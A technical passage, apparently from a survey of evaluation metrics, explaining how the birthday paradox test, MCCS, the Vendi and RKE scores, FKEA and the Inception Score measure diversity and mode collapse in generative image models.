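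A rough calculation shows that duplicates have little effect on IntDiv here. Suppose any two different molecules have a similarity of 0.14. A set of 2,500 different molecules then has an IntDiv of 0.860, and a set of 250 molecules with ten copies of each has 0.857. Replacing nine tenths of the molecules with duplicates therefore lowers the score by only 0.003, while the scores in the table differ by up to 0.019.

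### The birthday paradox test

Since duplicates make up so few of the pairs, it is more efficient to look only at the most similar ones. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, turned this into a test with four steps:

1. Draw a batch of s images from the generator.
2. Use an automatic distance to shortlist the closest pairs, for example the closest 20.
3. Have a person look through the shortlist for duplicates.
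4. Repeat with new batches to estimate how often a batch contains a duplicate.

The name comes from the fact that a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. Suppose a generator produces N different images with equal probability. The second image differs from the first with probability 1 − 1/N, the third differs from both with probability 1 − 2/N, and so on. The chance that all s images differ is the product of these terms. For small x, 1 − x is close to e^(−x), and the numbers from 1 to s − 1 add up to about s²/2, so

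P(at least one duplicate) ≈ 1 − exp(−s²/2N)

If a generator produces N distinct images with equal probability, and batches of s images contain a duplicate half the time, then N is about s²/(2 ln 2). For batches of 400, that is 160,000/1.386, or about 115,000. Arora and Zhang use the simpler estimate s², which gives 160,000.

The test is practical because the required batch size grows only with the square root of N. If a generator produces a million equally likely images, a batch of about 1,180 has an even chance of containing a duplicate. A batch of 400 has 79,800 pairs, which a computer can compare almost instantly. Human inspection takes the most effort, since ten batches with 20 shortlisted pairs each leave 200 pairs to check.

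A few batches give only a rough estimate of N. If 10 of 20 batches of 400 images contain a duplicate, the range within one standard error is about 85,000 to 163,000. If none of ten such batches contains a duplicate, N is above about 267,000 with 95% confidence, provided that the shortlist and the inspector missed no duplicates.

Generated images almost never match pixel for pixel, so N counts groups of images that an inspector would call the same. The result depends on how strict the inspector is. CelebA, for example, has more than 200,000 photographs of about 11,000 people. Even if every person were equally common, 400 real photographs would contain about seven pairs showing the same person. Applying the test to real photographs as well would show whether the inspector is counting repeated images or just different photographs of the same person.

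### When some images are more likely than others

The formula assumes that all N images are equally likely, an assumption that *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) also notes. If image i has probability pᵢ, two random draws match with probability Σpᵢ². For N equally likely images this is 1/N, so the test in effect estimates

β = 1/Σpᵢ²

which depends mostly on the commonest images. (The RKE score is built on a closely related quantity.) For even odds at 400 images, Arora and Zhang's own bound puts β at no more than about 115,500, practically the same as the estimate for equally likely images.

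β can be far smaller than the number of different images. Arora and Zhang imagine a generator that produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise draws evenly from an enormous collection. A batch of 20 then has a 61% chance of containing that image at least twice, and β is about 100, even if the generator can produce millions of images. They argue that such unevenness is itself a failure of training. This is fair for an image that takes up a tenth of the output, but the test cannot distinguish a generator with one heavily repeated image from one with a small repertoire. The inspector can, by checking whether the duplicates in different batches show the same image.

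The test also works when only part of the output is repetitive. If a group of N images accounts for a share ρ of the output, the chance of a duplicate in a batch of s images is at least about 1 − exp(−ρ²s²/2N). (Arora and Zhang print ρ instead of ρ², which overstates the chance unless ρ is close to 1.) If half the output comes from 10,000 images, a batch of 400 will contain a duplicate at least 86% of the time.

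Arora and Zhang call their estimates upper bounds because a better distance measure could only reveal more duplicates. This holds for β but not for the total number of images a generator can produce, which may be much larger than the estimate when some images are rare.

### What the test found in early GANs

Arora and Zhang first tested three GANs trained on CelebA, using pixel distance to make the shortlist. This works for faces because the photographs are centred and aligned. For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, and MIX+DCGAN, which combines three generators, batches of about 400 images contained a duplicate at least half the time. Batches of 640 contained one 90% of the time, which implies an N of about 89,000, reasonably close to the 115,000 implied by the smaller batches. The third GAN, ALI, also trains a network to turn images back into latent vectors. It needed batches of 1,000 to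 produce duplicates half the time, which implies an N of about 720,000, or a million by Arora and Zhang's simpler estimate.

The duplicates looked different from their nearest neighbours in the training set, so they were not copies of training photographs. These GANs had learned to produce new faces, but too few distinct ones.

Pixel distance was uninformative for CIFAR-10, so Arora and Zhang used a classifier's features instead. They tested each class separately with a Stacked GAN, the best model for that dataset at the time. The last column of the table gives their batch sizes converted with the formula for even odds.

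| Class | Batch size for a duplicate at least half the time | Implied number of equally likely images |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile, frog | 50 | 1,800 |
| Cat, truck | 100 | 7,200 |
| Horse | 200 | 29,000 |
| Dog | 300 | 65,000 |
| Aeroplane, bird, deer, ship | 500 | 180,000 |

CIFAR-10 has 6,000 pictures in each class, so the model's cars and frogs were less varied than the dataset. A single number for all ten classes would have hidden the hundredfold difference between them.

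The test gave no usable estimate in other cases. DCGAN's closest pairs on CIFAR-10 were mostly blurry blobs. On bedroom images, its closest pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples. The closest clean pairs did not look alike. Counting the corrupted images as duplicates would cap β at about 440, but that limit would reflect the noise rather than the variety of bedrooms. Faces from a variational autoencoder were too blurred to tell whether any two matched.

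The experiments followed a theoretical result that GAN training can come close to its best possible objective even when the generator produces few different images, because a discriminator of limited size cannot detect the lack of variety. *Do GANs learn the distribution?*, by Arora, Risteski and Zhang, starts from the same result. Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes and found that diversity rose almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off, though they called this a crude first test. ALI had a better result, but *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) proves that GANs of its type have a similar weakness.

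Replacing the human inspector with a network makes the test faster but changes what counts as a match. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) used FaceNet, a face-recognition network, to decide whether two generated faces matched. FaceNet recognises people, so it can count two quite different pictures of one person as a match. The paper estimated that its own model could produce about 60,000 distinct faces, three times the size of its training set, and compared this with five times for ALI. But ALI had ten times as many training images, so the ratios greatly understate the gap between the two estimates.

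Whoever does the matching, the test is blind to mode dropping, like any check that uses generated images alone.

### Finding an over-produced face

The birthday paradox test estimates how common repetition is overall. Wu and colleagues developed a way to find the particular face that a GAN produces too often, without access to its training data or parameters. Their method needs a good recognition network, and they used InsightFace for faces and RAM for vehicles.

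The recognition network turns each image into an embedding of length 1. The distance d between two images is the angle between their embeddings divided by π. Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 anchor images and up to a million others, then counted how many of the others lay within a fixed distance of each anchor. The anchor with the most neighbours marks the densest region. With a million comparison images, 10,000 anchors were enough to find roughly the same face each time. This search takes ten billion comparisons, far more than the birthday paradox test, though computers can do all of them.

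They then measured the density around an anchor with the Monte Carlo-based Collapse Score (MCCS):

s = (e^max(0, θ − d) − 1)/(e^θ − 1)

MCCS = 1/(1 − log(average s))

The similarity s is 1 for identical embeddings and falls to 0 at distance θ, the largest distance at which two images might show the same person. MCCS ranges from 0, when no image resembles the anchor, to 1, when every image matches it. Like IntDiv, it uses an average over pairs of images, but it includes only pairs that contain the anchor, so the other pairs do not dilute the effect of a dense cluster.

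In a StyleGAN trained on CelebA-HQ, the densest face scored 0.62 and a randomly chosen face scored 0.35. The 80 nearest neighbours of the densest face were almost identical to it, while those of the random face were varied. These scores don't measure how often a face is repeated. If the logarithm is natural, 0.35 corresponds to an average similarity of 0.16 between a random face and all the others, so faces that are only somewhat alike must contribute substantially to the score.

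To check the method, Wu and colleagues built a training set of 18,000 portraits of different people, 6,000 from each of three racial groups. They made a second version by adding 1,000 copies of one portrait from each group, then trained a StyleGAN on each set. The score of the densest face rose from 0.59 to 0.81, while FID rose only from 15.36 to 15.93. The small change in FID would be correct if the reference set contained the same copies. This shows that MCCS detects repetition, whether it comes from the training set or from a fault in training.

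These copies would hardly have changed an average over pairs. If the second model produced them as often as they occurred in its training set, fewer than one random pair in a hundred would show the same copied face twice. At that rate, the birthday paradox test would have detected them easily, with an even chance of a duplicate in a batch of about 18 images.

Among well-known GANs of the time, the densest face scored 0.64 for StyleGAN trained on FFHQ and 0.72 for PGGAN, the progressively grown model of Karras and colleagues, trained on CelebA-HQ. For cars, StyleGAN2 scored 0.56 and BigGAN 0.69. These scores can't be compared with the face scores because they come from a different recognition network. Every collection has a densest face, so 0.64 means little without the score for real portraits in which no person is repeated.

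Wu and colleagues tested possible causes of the collapse. When they trained on a dataset balanced by race and gender, with no repeated people, the densest face still scored 0.62. Ten training runs with different random starting points had nearly the same average score. Training for longer lowered the average from 0.51 to 0.43, and PGGAN scored about 0.1 higher than StyleGAN at every resolution. They concluded that none of these factors causes the collapse. But training time and architecture clearly affected its severity, so the results support only the narrower claim that changing any one factor did not remove it.

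They also tried two ways of producing the densest face less often. Both change how the latent vectors are drawn, without changing the generator. One divides a sample of latent vectors into clusters, counts how many close matches to the face each cluster produces, and draws less often from clusters with many matches. For a StyleGAN trained on CelebA-HQ, this lowered the densest face's score from 0.66 to 0.61, while FID rose from 5.93 to 5.95.

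The other method took the latent vectors of the 100 closest matches among a million images, treated the space between them as the dense region, and rejected some of the new vectors that fell inside it. For a PGGAN trained on FFHQ, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.64 and FID rose from 9.43 to 9.46. This method is slower, though Wu and colleagues often found it better at preserving image quality. The description cannot be complete if taken literally, because PGGAN's standard latent vectors have 512 numbers and the space between 100 points has no volume in 512 dimensions, so a new random vector would never land in it. The working version presumably used a looser boundary.

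Both corrections require control over the latent vectors, which an online service that returns only finished images may not allow. They can make an over-produced face rarer but cannot add faces that the generator can't produce. The diagnosis needs only images, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that recognition networks make mistakes on generated images. Even a perfect network would miss the lack of variety if every face belonged to a different person but all had the same pose, lighting and background.

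## Counting effective types with the Vendi and RKE scores

IntDiv and the Vendi Score use the same similarities, but only the Vendi Score was low for the molecules with hidden duplicates. IntDiv averages the similarities, while the Vendi Score converts them into an effective number of types. If a generator drops from 1,000 fully distinct, equally common types to 100 such types, its Vendi Score also drops from 1,000 to 100.

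### From similarities to a number of types

Friedman and Dieng took the idea from ecology. Ecologists often measure the diversity of a habitat as the exponential of the Shannon entropy of its species' shares. A habitat with n equally common species then scores n, and one dominated by a single species scores little more than 1. This needs a list of species and a count for each, which rarely exist for generated images. The Vendi Score gets its shares from the similarity matrix instead. For n images, the calculation has five steps:

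1. Compute the similarity k(xᵢ, xⱼ) of every pair and arrange the results in an n-by-n matrix K. Its diagonal is all ones, because each image has a similarity of 1 with itself.
2. Divide every entry by n, so that the diagonal adds up to 1.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n.
4. Compute their Shannon entropy, H = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ, with natural logarithms and 0 log 0 counted as 0.
5. Take the exponential, e^H.

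An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor. The eigenvalues of K/n add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is 1. The kernel must also be positive semidefinite, so no eigenvalue is negative. The eigenvalues can therefore be treated as shares of a whole, and their entropy is well defined.

For two images with a similarity of 0.9, K/2 has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.45 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, because it multiplies the vector (1, 1) by 0.95 and the vector (1, −1) by 0.05. The entropy is 0.199, so the Vendi score is e^0.199, or 1.22. Two identical images would score 1, and two with a similarity of 0 would score 2. A pair with a similarity of 0.5 scores 1.75, so images have to be very alike before the score falls close to 1.

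Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, prove that when a set consists of exact copies of a few fully distinct images, each type contributes one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to its share of the set. Three copies of one image and a single copy of another give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and the ecologists' formula and the Vendi Score give the same result. Two images with a similarity of 0.5 have the same eigenvalues, so a score of 1.75 can come from uneven shares or from partial likeness.

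The eigenvalues also depend on correlations between features, which IntDiv does not capture. The set of red circles and blue squares has a Vendi Score of 2. With all four combinations of shape and colour, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the score rises to 2.83. It stays below 4 because each image has a similarity of 0.5 to two of the other types.

If a set divides into groups with no similarity between them, its Vendi Score is the effective number of groups times a weighted geometric mean of the groups' own scores. Suppose a GAN draws all ten digits equally often, different digits have a similarity of 0, and each digit's images alone score 5. The set scores 10 × 5 = 50. If one digit collapses to a single image, the score falls to 10 × 5^0.9, or 42.6. If the GAN stops drawing that digit and draws the other nine more often, the score is 9 × 5 = 45. Intra-mode collapse lowers the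 score more here than losing the whole digit does, because the copies still make up a tenth of the sample. A user cannot tell from a fall in the score which of the two happened.

### Giving more or less weight to rare types

If one of ten fully distinct types has 91% of the images and the other nine have 1% each, a count of modes gives 10, while the Vendi Score is exp(−0.91 log 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 log 0.01), or 1.65. The Vendi Score reflects what a user sees in a handful of images, nearly all of which will be of one type. The count is more useful to someone who needs the rare types to exist at all.

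Ecologists handle this choice with a family of formulas called Hill numbers, and Pasarkar and Dieng extended the Vendi Score in the same way. The score of order α is

VS_α = (Σ λᵢ^α)^(1/(1 − α))

The formula is undefined at α = 1 because its exponent divides by zero, but it approaches the ordinary Vendi Score as α approaches 1. Order 0 counts the non-zero eigenvalues. Order 2 is the RKE score, 1/Σλᵢ², and infinite order is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The table shows the scores at several orders for the ten types above, before and after one rare type disappears and the dominant type grows to 92%.

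| Order | All ten types | One rare type lost | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 10% |
| 1 (Vendi Score) | 1.65 | 1.56 | 5% |
| 2 (RKE score) | 1.21 | 1.18 | 2% |
| Infinite | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1% |

Scores with orders below 1 are most sensitive to rare types, while those with high orders depend almost entirely on the most common ones. For a given set of images, the score never rises as the order increases. Ten equally common, fully distinct types would give a score of 10 at every order, so a wide gap between scores at different orders indicates uneven eigenvalues.

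Very low orders work less well on real images because no two images are identical. Every small difference adds a small eigenvalue, so order 0 just returns the number of images. Pasarkar and Dieng had the same problem at order 0.1 with simulated samples of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide. They compared 20,000 samples covering all the molecule's shapes with 20,000 that lacked its left-handed form, which normally makes up about 1%. The scores of order 0.5 and 1 changed significantly, while those at the lowest and highest orders hardly changed. They still recommend orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity in generative models, though their experiment favours the upper end of that range.

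Pasarkar and Dieng also recommend infinite order for detecting duplicates, but their evidence for this is weak. Among image generators trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, those with higher infinite-order scores tended to produce images closer to their training data. They concluded that a high score indicates groups of duplicates around memorised images. By their own definition, however, a large group of duplicates should lower the score, because it raises the largest eigenvalue. The correlation may only mean that the better models produced images that were both closer to the data and less dominated by any one kind of image.

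### RKE and the probability of a duplicate

*An Information-Theoretic Evaluation of Generative Models in Learning Multi-modal Distributions* (Jalali, Li and Farnia, 2023) proposed using the order-2 entropy to evaluate image generators. It calls the entropy, which is a logarithm, "RKE" and its exponential the "RKE mode count". Ospanov and colleagues call the exponential the RKE score. Published values on the two scales are comparable only after conversion to the same scale.

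Order 2 needs only the sum of the squared similarities, so a program can compute it without finding any eigenvalues. For a symmetric matrix, the squared eigenvalues add up to the same total as the squared entries. The entries of K/n are the similarities divided by n, so

RKE = 1/Σλᵢ² = 1/[(1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)²]

The denominator is the average squared similarity over all pairs, including each image paired with itself. For the two images with a similarity of 0.9, the squares are 1, 1, 0.81 and 0.81. Their average is 0.905, and RKE is 1.10. As the sample grows, the average approaches its expected value for two independent random images X and X′ from the generator, which gives

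RKE = 1/E[k(X, X′)²]

If the kernel is 1 for duplicates and 0 for all other pairs, squaring it changes nothing, and its expected value is the probability that two random images are duplicates. RKE is the inverse of that probability. *Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse* (2024) notes that the logarithm of RKE reduces to the ordinary order-2 Rényi entropy with this kernel. If image i has probability pᵢ, RKE is 1/Σpᵢ², which is the quantity β that the birthday paradox test estimates. In the example with shares of 91% and nine times 1%, two random images match with probability 0.829, so RKE is 1/0.829, or 1.21.

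The birthday paradox test can still measure far larger values of β from small batches than RKE can. RKE counts the n pairs of an image with itself, which add 1/n to the denominator and keep the score from exceeding n. For a generator with a β of 115,000, the estimate for DCGAN's faces, a batch of 400 images would have an RKE of about 398.6 with the strict kernel, against exactly 400 for a generator that never repeats an image. The birthday paradox test leaves out the self-pairs, and half of such batches would contain a duplicate. RKE has the advantages that it needs no human inspector and counts near-duplicates partially.

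Partial counting also lets weak similarities add up. Suppose, as in the rough calculation for IntDiv, that any two different molecules have a similarity of 0.14. The table compares a set of 2,500 different molecules with a set of 250 different molecules, each appearing ten times.

| Score | 2,500 different molecules | 250 molecules, ten copies each |
|---|---|---|
| IntDiv | 0.860 | 0.857 |
| Vendi Score | 1,250 | 170 |
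| RKE score | 50 | 43 |
| Infinite order | 7.1 | 7.0 |

The Vendi Score falls by 86% and RKE by only 15%. With a background similarity of 0.14, RKE cannot exceed 1/0.14², or 51, however many different molecules the set contains. RKE is therefore a poor choice for finding scattered duplicates when the kernel gives unrelated images a noticeable similarity. A Gaussian kernel with a narrower bandwidth reduces the problem. The infinite-order Vendi Score is almost useless for detecting duplicates spread over many types, because it depends only on the largest eigenvalue, which mostly reflects what all the molecules have in common.

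### When the score equals the number of modes

Jalali and colleagues prove that RKE counts modes under certain conditions. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared similarity of two images at distance d is exp(−d²/σ²). This is nearly 1 for images of the same type if they are very close together compared with σ, and nearly 0 for images of different types if the types are far apart compared with σ. When both conditions hold, the kernel behaves like the strict duplicate kernel applied to types, and RKE is 1/Σωᵢ², where ωᵢ is the share of type i. With equal shares, this is the number of types.

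They tested this on two-dimensional toy data with 8 or 25 clusters. A GAN with the original design scored 1.1 on the 8 clusters and 4.0 on the 25, which matched its visible collapse. A Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, a later design with a different loss, scored 8.9 and 25.2. The slight overcount probably comes from the spread within each cluster and stray points between clusters.

These conditions are hard to meet with real images. Let δ be the typical distance between two images of the same type. A single type should score about 1, and keeping its RKE below 1.1 requires σ to be at least 3.2δ. For the squared similarity between types to stay below 0.01, they have to be at least 2.1σ apart, or about 7δ. A photograph of a dog and one of a wolf are unlikely to be seven times as far apart as two photographs of dogs. An RKE of 40 on real images therefore means that they are as varied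 as 40 fully distinct types under this kernel, but they probably won't form 40 recognisable clusters.

The ordering of scores may be more dependable than their values. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on sequences of five datasets with 10,000 items each. Across a sequence, the number of categories rose from 10 to 50, the evenness of their sizes changed, or the categories moved further apart. On simulated embeddings, the Vendi Score and RKE both put the datasets in nearly the right order in all three cases, at every embedding size from 256 to 4,096 dimensions. Both also did better than the mean distance between pairs, the most common measure in language research.

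The results were weaker on sentences from Wikipedia. The Vendi Score's average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.77, compared with 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings. Su and colleagues, who did not test images, also found that no measure responded to only one of the three changes, so you cannot tell from a falling Vendi Score whether a generator has lost types, produces them less evenly or makes them more alike.

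### What a cosine kernel leaves out

Friedman and Dieng scored images with cosine similarity between Inception embeddings. This is the dot product of two embeddings after each is divided by its length to give a vector u of length 1. With this kernel, the Vendi Score has the same kind of limitation as FID.

Let U be the table whose n rows are the normalised embeddings, each with d numbers. The normalised kernel matrix K/n is then UUᵀ/n. Multiplying in the other order gives UᵀU/n, a d-by-d matrix that is the average of the outer products uuᵀ, where each uuᵀ is the table of all pairwise products of one image's features. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues. If UUᵀv = nλv, multiplying both sides by Uᵀ gives UᵀU(Uᵀv) = nλ(Uᵀv), so λ is also an eigenvalue of the smaller matrix.

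With a cosine kernel, Vendi Scores of every order depend only on the average outer product of the normalised embeddings. This matrix equals the embeddings' covariance plus the outer product of their mean with itself. Two image sets whose normalised embeddings have the same mean and covariance therefore get the same score, even if they differ in other ways. FID also uses only means and covariances, but it computes them from unnormalised embeddings and compares them with those of a reference set.

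The problem is easy to see with two-feature embeddings, where each normalised embedding is a point on a circle of radius 1. The table gives the RKE scores of four generators, using a cosine kernel and a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.2.

| Output of the generator | Cosine kernel | Gaussian kernel, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two images in opposite directions, repeated | 1 | 2.0 |
| Two images at right angles, repeated | 2 | 2.0 |
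| Three images 120° apart, repeated | 2 | 3.0 |
| Unlimited images, spread evenly round the circle | 2 | 17.7 |

The cosine kernel cannot distinguish a generator with two images from one with unlimited variety, because their embeddings have the same average outer product. It also counts two opposite embeddings as one type, since u and −u have the same outer product. Inception's embeddings avoid the second error because they contain no negative numbers, but many other encoders produce both positive and negative numbers.

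A cosine-kernel score computed from d-dimensional features cannot exceed d. The limit is 2,048 for Inception features, though the real CIFAR-10 photographs scored only 19.5 in Friedman and Dieng's test. A GAN that repeated a small set of images could in principle get the same score as the real data by matching the average outer product of its features. No one has shown that a trained GAN has done this, or that one has brought FID to zero by repeating points.

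A Gaussian kernel can avoid this problem. It is also a dot product, but it uses infinitely many features of each embedding, and the averages of their products depend on more than the embeddings' mean and covariance. But the bandwidth σ has to suit the distances in the data. With σ = 5, the three repeated images and the full circle both score 1.08.

### A test with 1,000 known types

Stacked MNIST, with its 1,000 equally common combinations of three digits, lets researchers compare the Vendi Score with a direct count of modes. Friedman and Dieng trained two GANs, PresGAN and Self-conditioned GAN, that were already known to find every combination. Both used the same network design and the same 60,000 training images. Every five epochs (passes through the training data), they drew 10,000 images from each GAN, and reported the epoch with the highest Vendi Score.

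| Source of the images | Modes found | Effective number from class shares | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-conditioned GAN | 1,000 | 921.0 | 746.7 |
| PresGAN | 1,000 | 948.7 | 866.6 |
| Real data | 1,000 | 950.8 | 943.7 |

Both GANs have a perfect mode count, but the Vendi Score separates them from each other and from the data. The middle column, the exponential of the entropy of the class shares, shows that uneven shares explain little of this difference. The real data's 950.8 is about what perfectly equal classes would give in a sample of this size. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) cites a classical correction by which the entropy of 1,000 equally common types comes out about 0.05 too low in 10,000 draws, and e^−0.05 × 1,000 is 951. PresGAN's classes were thus almost perfectly balanced.

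Friedman and Dieng concluded that the Vendi Score captures further aspects of diversity. Their kernel suggests a narrower reading. They did not compare general image embeddings but the outputs of a digit classifier trained on labelled MNIST images:

k(x, x′) = Σ_y √(p(y|x) · p(y|x′))

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to combination y for image x. If the classifier is certain about every image, k is 1 for two images of the same combination and 0 otherwise. The Vendi Score then equals the effective number computed from the class shares. It can be lower only if the classifier splits its probability for some images between combinations, for example because a digit looks partly like a 4 and partly like a 9.

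The gap between the last two columns therefore comes entirely from images the classifier found ambiguous. The gap was 7 for the real data, 82 for PresGAN and 174 for Self-conditioned GAN. Ambiguous digits could reflect poor fidelity as much as poor diversity. The kernel also ignores differences in handwriting unless they affect the classifier's confidence. A GAN that generated each combination equally often, always with the same clearly legible image, would score at least as well as the real data despite complete intra-mode collapse.

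Friedman and Dieng also used the cosine similarity of raw pixels as a kernel, which required no labels or training. They took 500 real MNIST digits at a time, drawn from between one and ten classes. The Vendi Score rose roughly in line with the number of classes up to six, then fluctuated, so with this kernel it might not reveal that a generator had dropped three or four digits. Friedman and Dieng suggest that the digits added later may resemble the earlier ones or vary little among themselves.

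### Computing the scores for large samples

Finding the eigenvalues of an n-by-n matrix takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the sample multiplies the time by eight. With a cosine kernel, the smaller d-by-d matrix can be used instead. This takes time proportional to d²n, the same as for FID, so 50,000 images are feasible. A Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, so there is no smaller matrix to use. For this reason, Farnia and colleagues still limited their exact Vendi Scores to 20,000 images in 2026.

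RKE, the order-2 score, can be computed from only the n² squared similarities. Ospanov and colleagues proved that computing the score for any other order is at least as hard as multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The fastest known method for that multiplication takes time proportional to about n^2.37, and practical programs are slower.

Their solution for the Gaussian kernel is Fourier-based Kernel Entropy Approximation (FKEA). It replaces the infinitely many features with a limited number of random ones:

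1. Draw r random vectors ω₁, …, ω_r, each with as many numbers as an embedding. Every number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ.
2. For each embedding x, compute cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) for every ω and divide them all by √r. This gives a list of 2r features.
3. Average the outer products of these lists over all the images, which gives a 2r-by-2r matrix.
4. Find the eigenvalues of this matrix and use them in the formula for the chosen order.

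Because cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), the dot product of two images' feature lists is the average of cos(ω·(x − x′)) over the r random vectors ω. As r grows, this average approaches the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²). Images can be processed one at a time, so the computation grows only in proportion to n and doesn't require storing the full kernel matrix in memory.

Ospanov and colleagues timed the methods on DINOv2 embeddings of ImageNet photographs, using RTX 3090 graphics cards.

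| Method | 10,000 images | 30,000 images | 250,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Vendi Score | 286 s | 5,488 s | Out of memory |
| Exact RKE | 217 s | 4,007 s | Out of memory |
| FKEA Vendi Score, 8,000 features | 11 s | 27 s | 267 s |
| FKEA Vendi Score, 16,000 features | 48 s | 130 s | 1,236 s |

The exact methods ran out of memory at 40,000 images. The running times for exact RKE seem to reflect the program used, because they rose more than eighteenfold between 10,000 and 30,000 images while the number of pairs rose ninefold. Exact RKE would need little memory if the program computed the similarities in blocks and summed their squares.

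FKEA's mathematical error guarantee is too loose to be useful for very diverse data. With probability 1 − p, the square root of the summed squared errors in the eigenvalues is at most √(8 log(n/2p)/r). For 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 16,000 features (r = 8,000) and 95% confidence, this limit is 0.118. The square root of the summed squared eigenvalues is 1/√RKE, which is 0.032 for those photographs if we use the FKEA estimate of 997 for RKE that Ospanov and colleagues report. The error limit is therefore almost four times as large as the eigenvalues by the same measure. FKEA's accuracy has to be checked against exact scores instead, and its estimates matched them closely on handwritten digits.

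The number of features also limits the score, which cannot exceed the number of eigenvalues, 2r. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) found that exact Vendi Scores with a Gaussian kernel were still rising at 20,000 images, whereas FKEA's estimates levelled off at the value of a truncated Vendi Score. FKEA scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of features, encoder and bandwidth. The approximation also requires a kernel that depends only on the difference between two embeddings, which rules out polynomial kernels.

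### Seeing which clusters the score counted

A user can identify the types behind an effective number from the eigenvectors of FKEA's matrix. Each eigenvector assigns a value to every image, and sorting the images by that value brings a group of similar ones to the top. The corresponding eigenvalue indicates how much the group contributes. If the leading group consists of near-identical faces, the user has found the generator's most repeated output without the ten billion comparisons of Wu and colleagues' search.

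Ospanov and colleagues looked at the 20 highest-ranked images for each of the top ten eigenvectors on a set of coloured handwritten digits, and the groups matched the ten digits. The groups were less clean on ImageNet, where one of the leading groups mixed elephants with foxes in a sample of 10,000 photographs, but they improved as the sample grew towards 250,000. The groups also depended on the encoder. CLIP grouped pictures by object, such as birds, dogs or insects, while SwAV, another network trained without labels, put more emphasis on setting, such as animals on grass or on a white background. A user measuring variety in species could tell from these groups that SwAV was the wrong choice.

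Each eigenvector matches a single type only when the types are well separated and differ in frequency. If two types are fully distinct and equally common, they have the same eigenvalue, and any mixture of their two eigenvectors is equally valid. This likely happened in a test on text by Ospanov and colleagues, who generated 5,000 paragraphs about each of 100 countries. Some leading eigenvectors matched one country, such as Azerbaijan or Belarus, but the first combined Burkina Faso, Benin, Chad, Burundi and Cameroon. Similar content probably contributed too, since all five countries are in Africa. A mixed group is therefore not evidence that the generator has blended two types, and users should look at several eigenvectors before deciding what the score has counted.

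## Diversity scores from classifiers, random networks and distances

The Vendi and RKE scores depend on the chosen kernel. Other scores avoid that choice by using a classifier's predictions, the errors of a small network trained on part of the sample, or distances examined at many scales.

### The Inception Score

Before FID, researchers often asked people to judge generated images, but the verdicts shifted with the judges' motivation and with feedback on their mistakes. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed the Inception Score as an automatic substitute. It uses the Inception network's final output instead of its embedding. For each image x, this is a list p(y|x) of probabilities, one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The average of these lists over all the generated images is p(y), and the score is

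IS = exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))])

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y|x) log(p(y|x)/p(y)), which measures how far an image's own list is from the average list. The exponent equals H(y) − H(y|x), as Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show. Here H(y) is the entropy of the average list and H(y|x) is the average entropy of the individual lists. The exponential of an entropy is an effective number, so the score is a ratio:

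IS = effective number of classes in the whole set / effective number of classes per image

The numerator grows as the images spread over more classes. The denominator shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain about each image, which Salimans and colleagues took as a sign that the image contains a recognisable object.

The score ranges from 1 to 1,000. To reach 1,000, a generator must produce every class equally often, and the classifier must be certain about every image. A generator with one perfect image per class meets both conditions, as does one with a million different images per class, so complete intra-mode collapse does not lower the score. *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets* (2018) likewise states that the score measures only diversity between classes. The score also does not penalize a generator for replaying its training images.

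The ratio mixes variety with fidelity. If a GAN draws 100 classes equally often and the classifier is certain about every image, the score is 100/1 = 100. The score is also 1,000/10 = 100 if a GAN draws all 1,000 classes equally often, but so unclearly that the classifier splits its probability evenly between ten classes for each image.

Real CIFAR-10 photographs score about 9.9, but the score doesn't count the dataset's ten classes. Barratt and Sharma found that Inception's predictions for a CIFAR-10 picture had an average entropy of 4.66 bits, equivalent to about 25 equally likely classes. The whole set must then cover about 250 ImageNet classes to give a ratio near 10. The most common predictions included "milk can" and "fox squirrel". The average entropy was 1.97 bits for ImageNet's own photographs and 6.51 bits for random pixels, so by this measure the CIFAR-10 pictures were closer to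 noise than to ImageNet.

A high score is also easy to fake. Barratt and Sharma took images from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and adjusted the pixels slightly to push the classifier towards each ImageNet class in turn. The images looked no more natural but scored 900, when the best published scores were around 10. Even without manipulation, a generator can score higher than the real data by producing exaggerated examples that are easier to classify.

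### Why the Inception Score is only weakly reference-free

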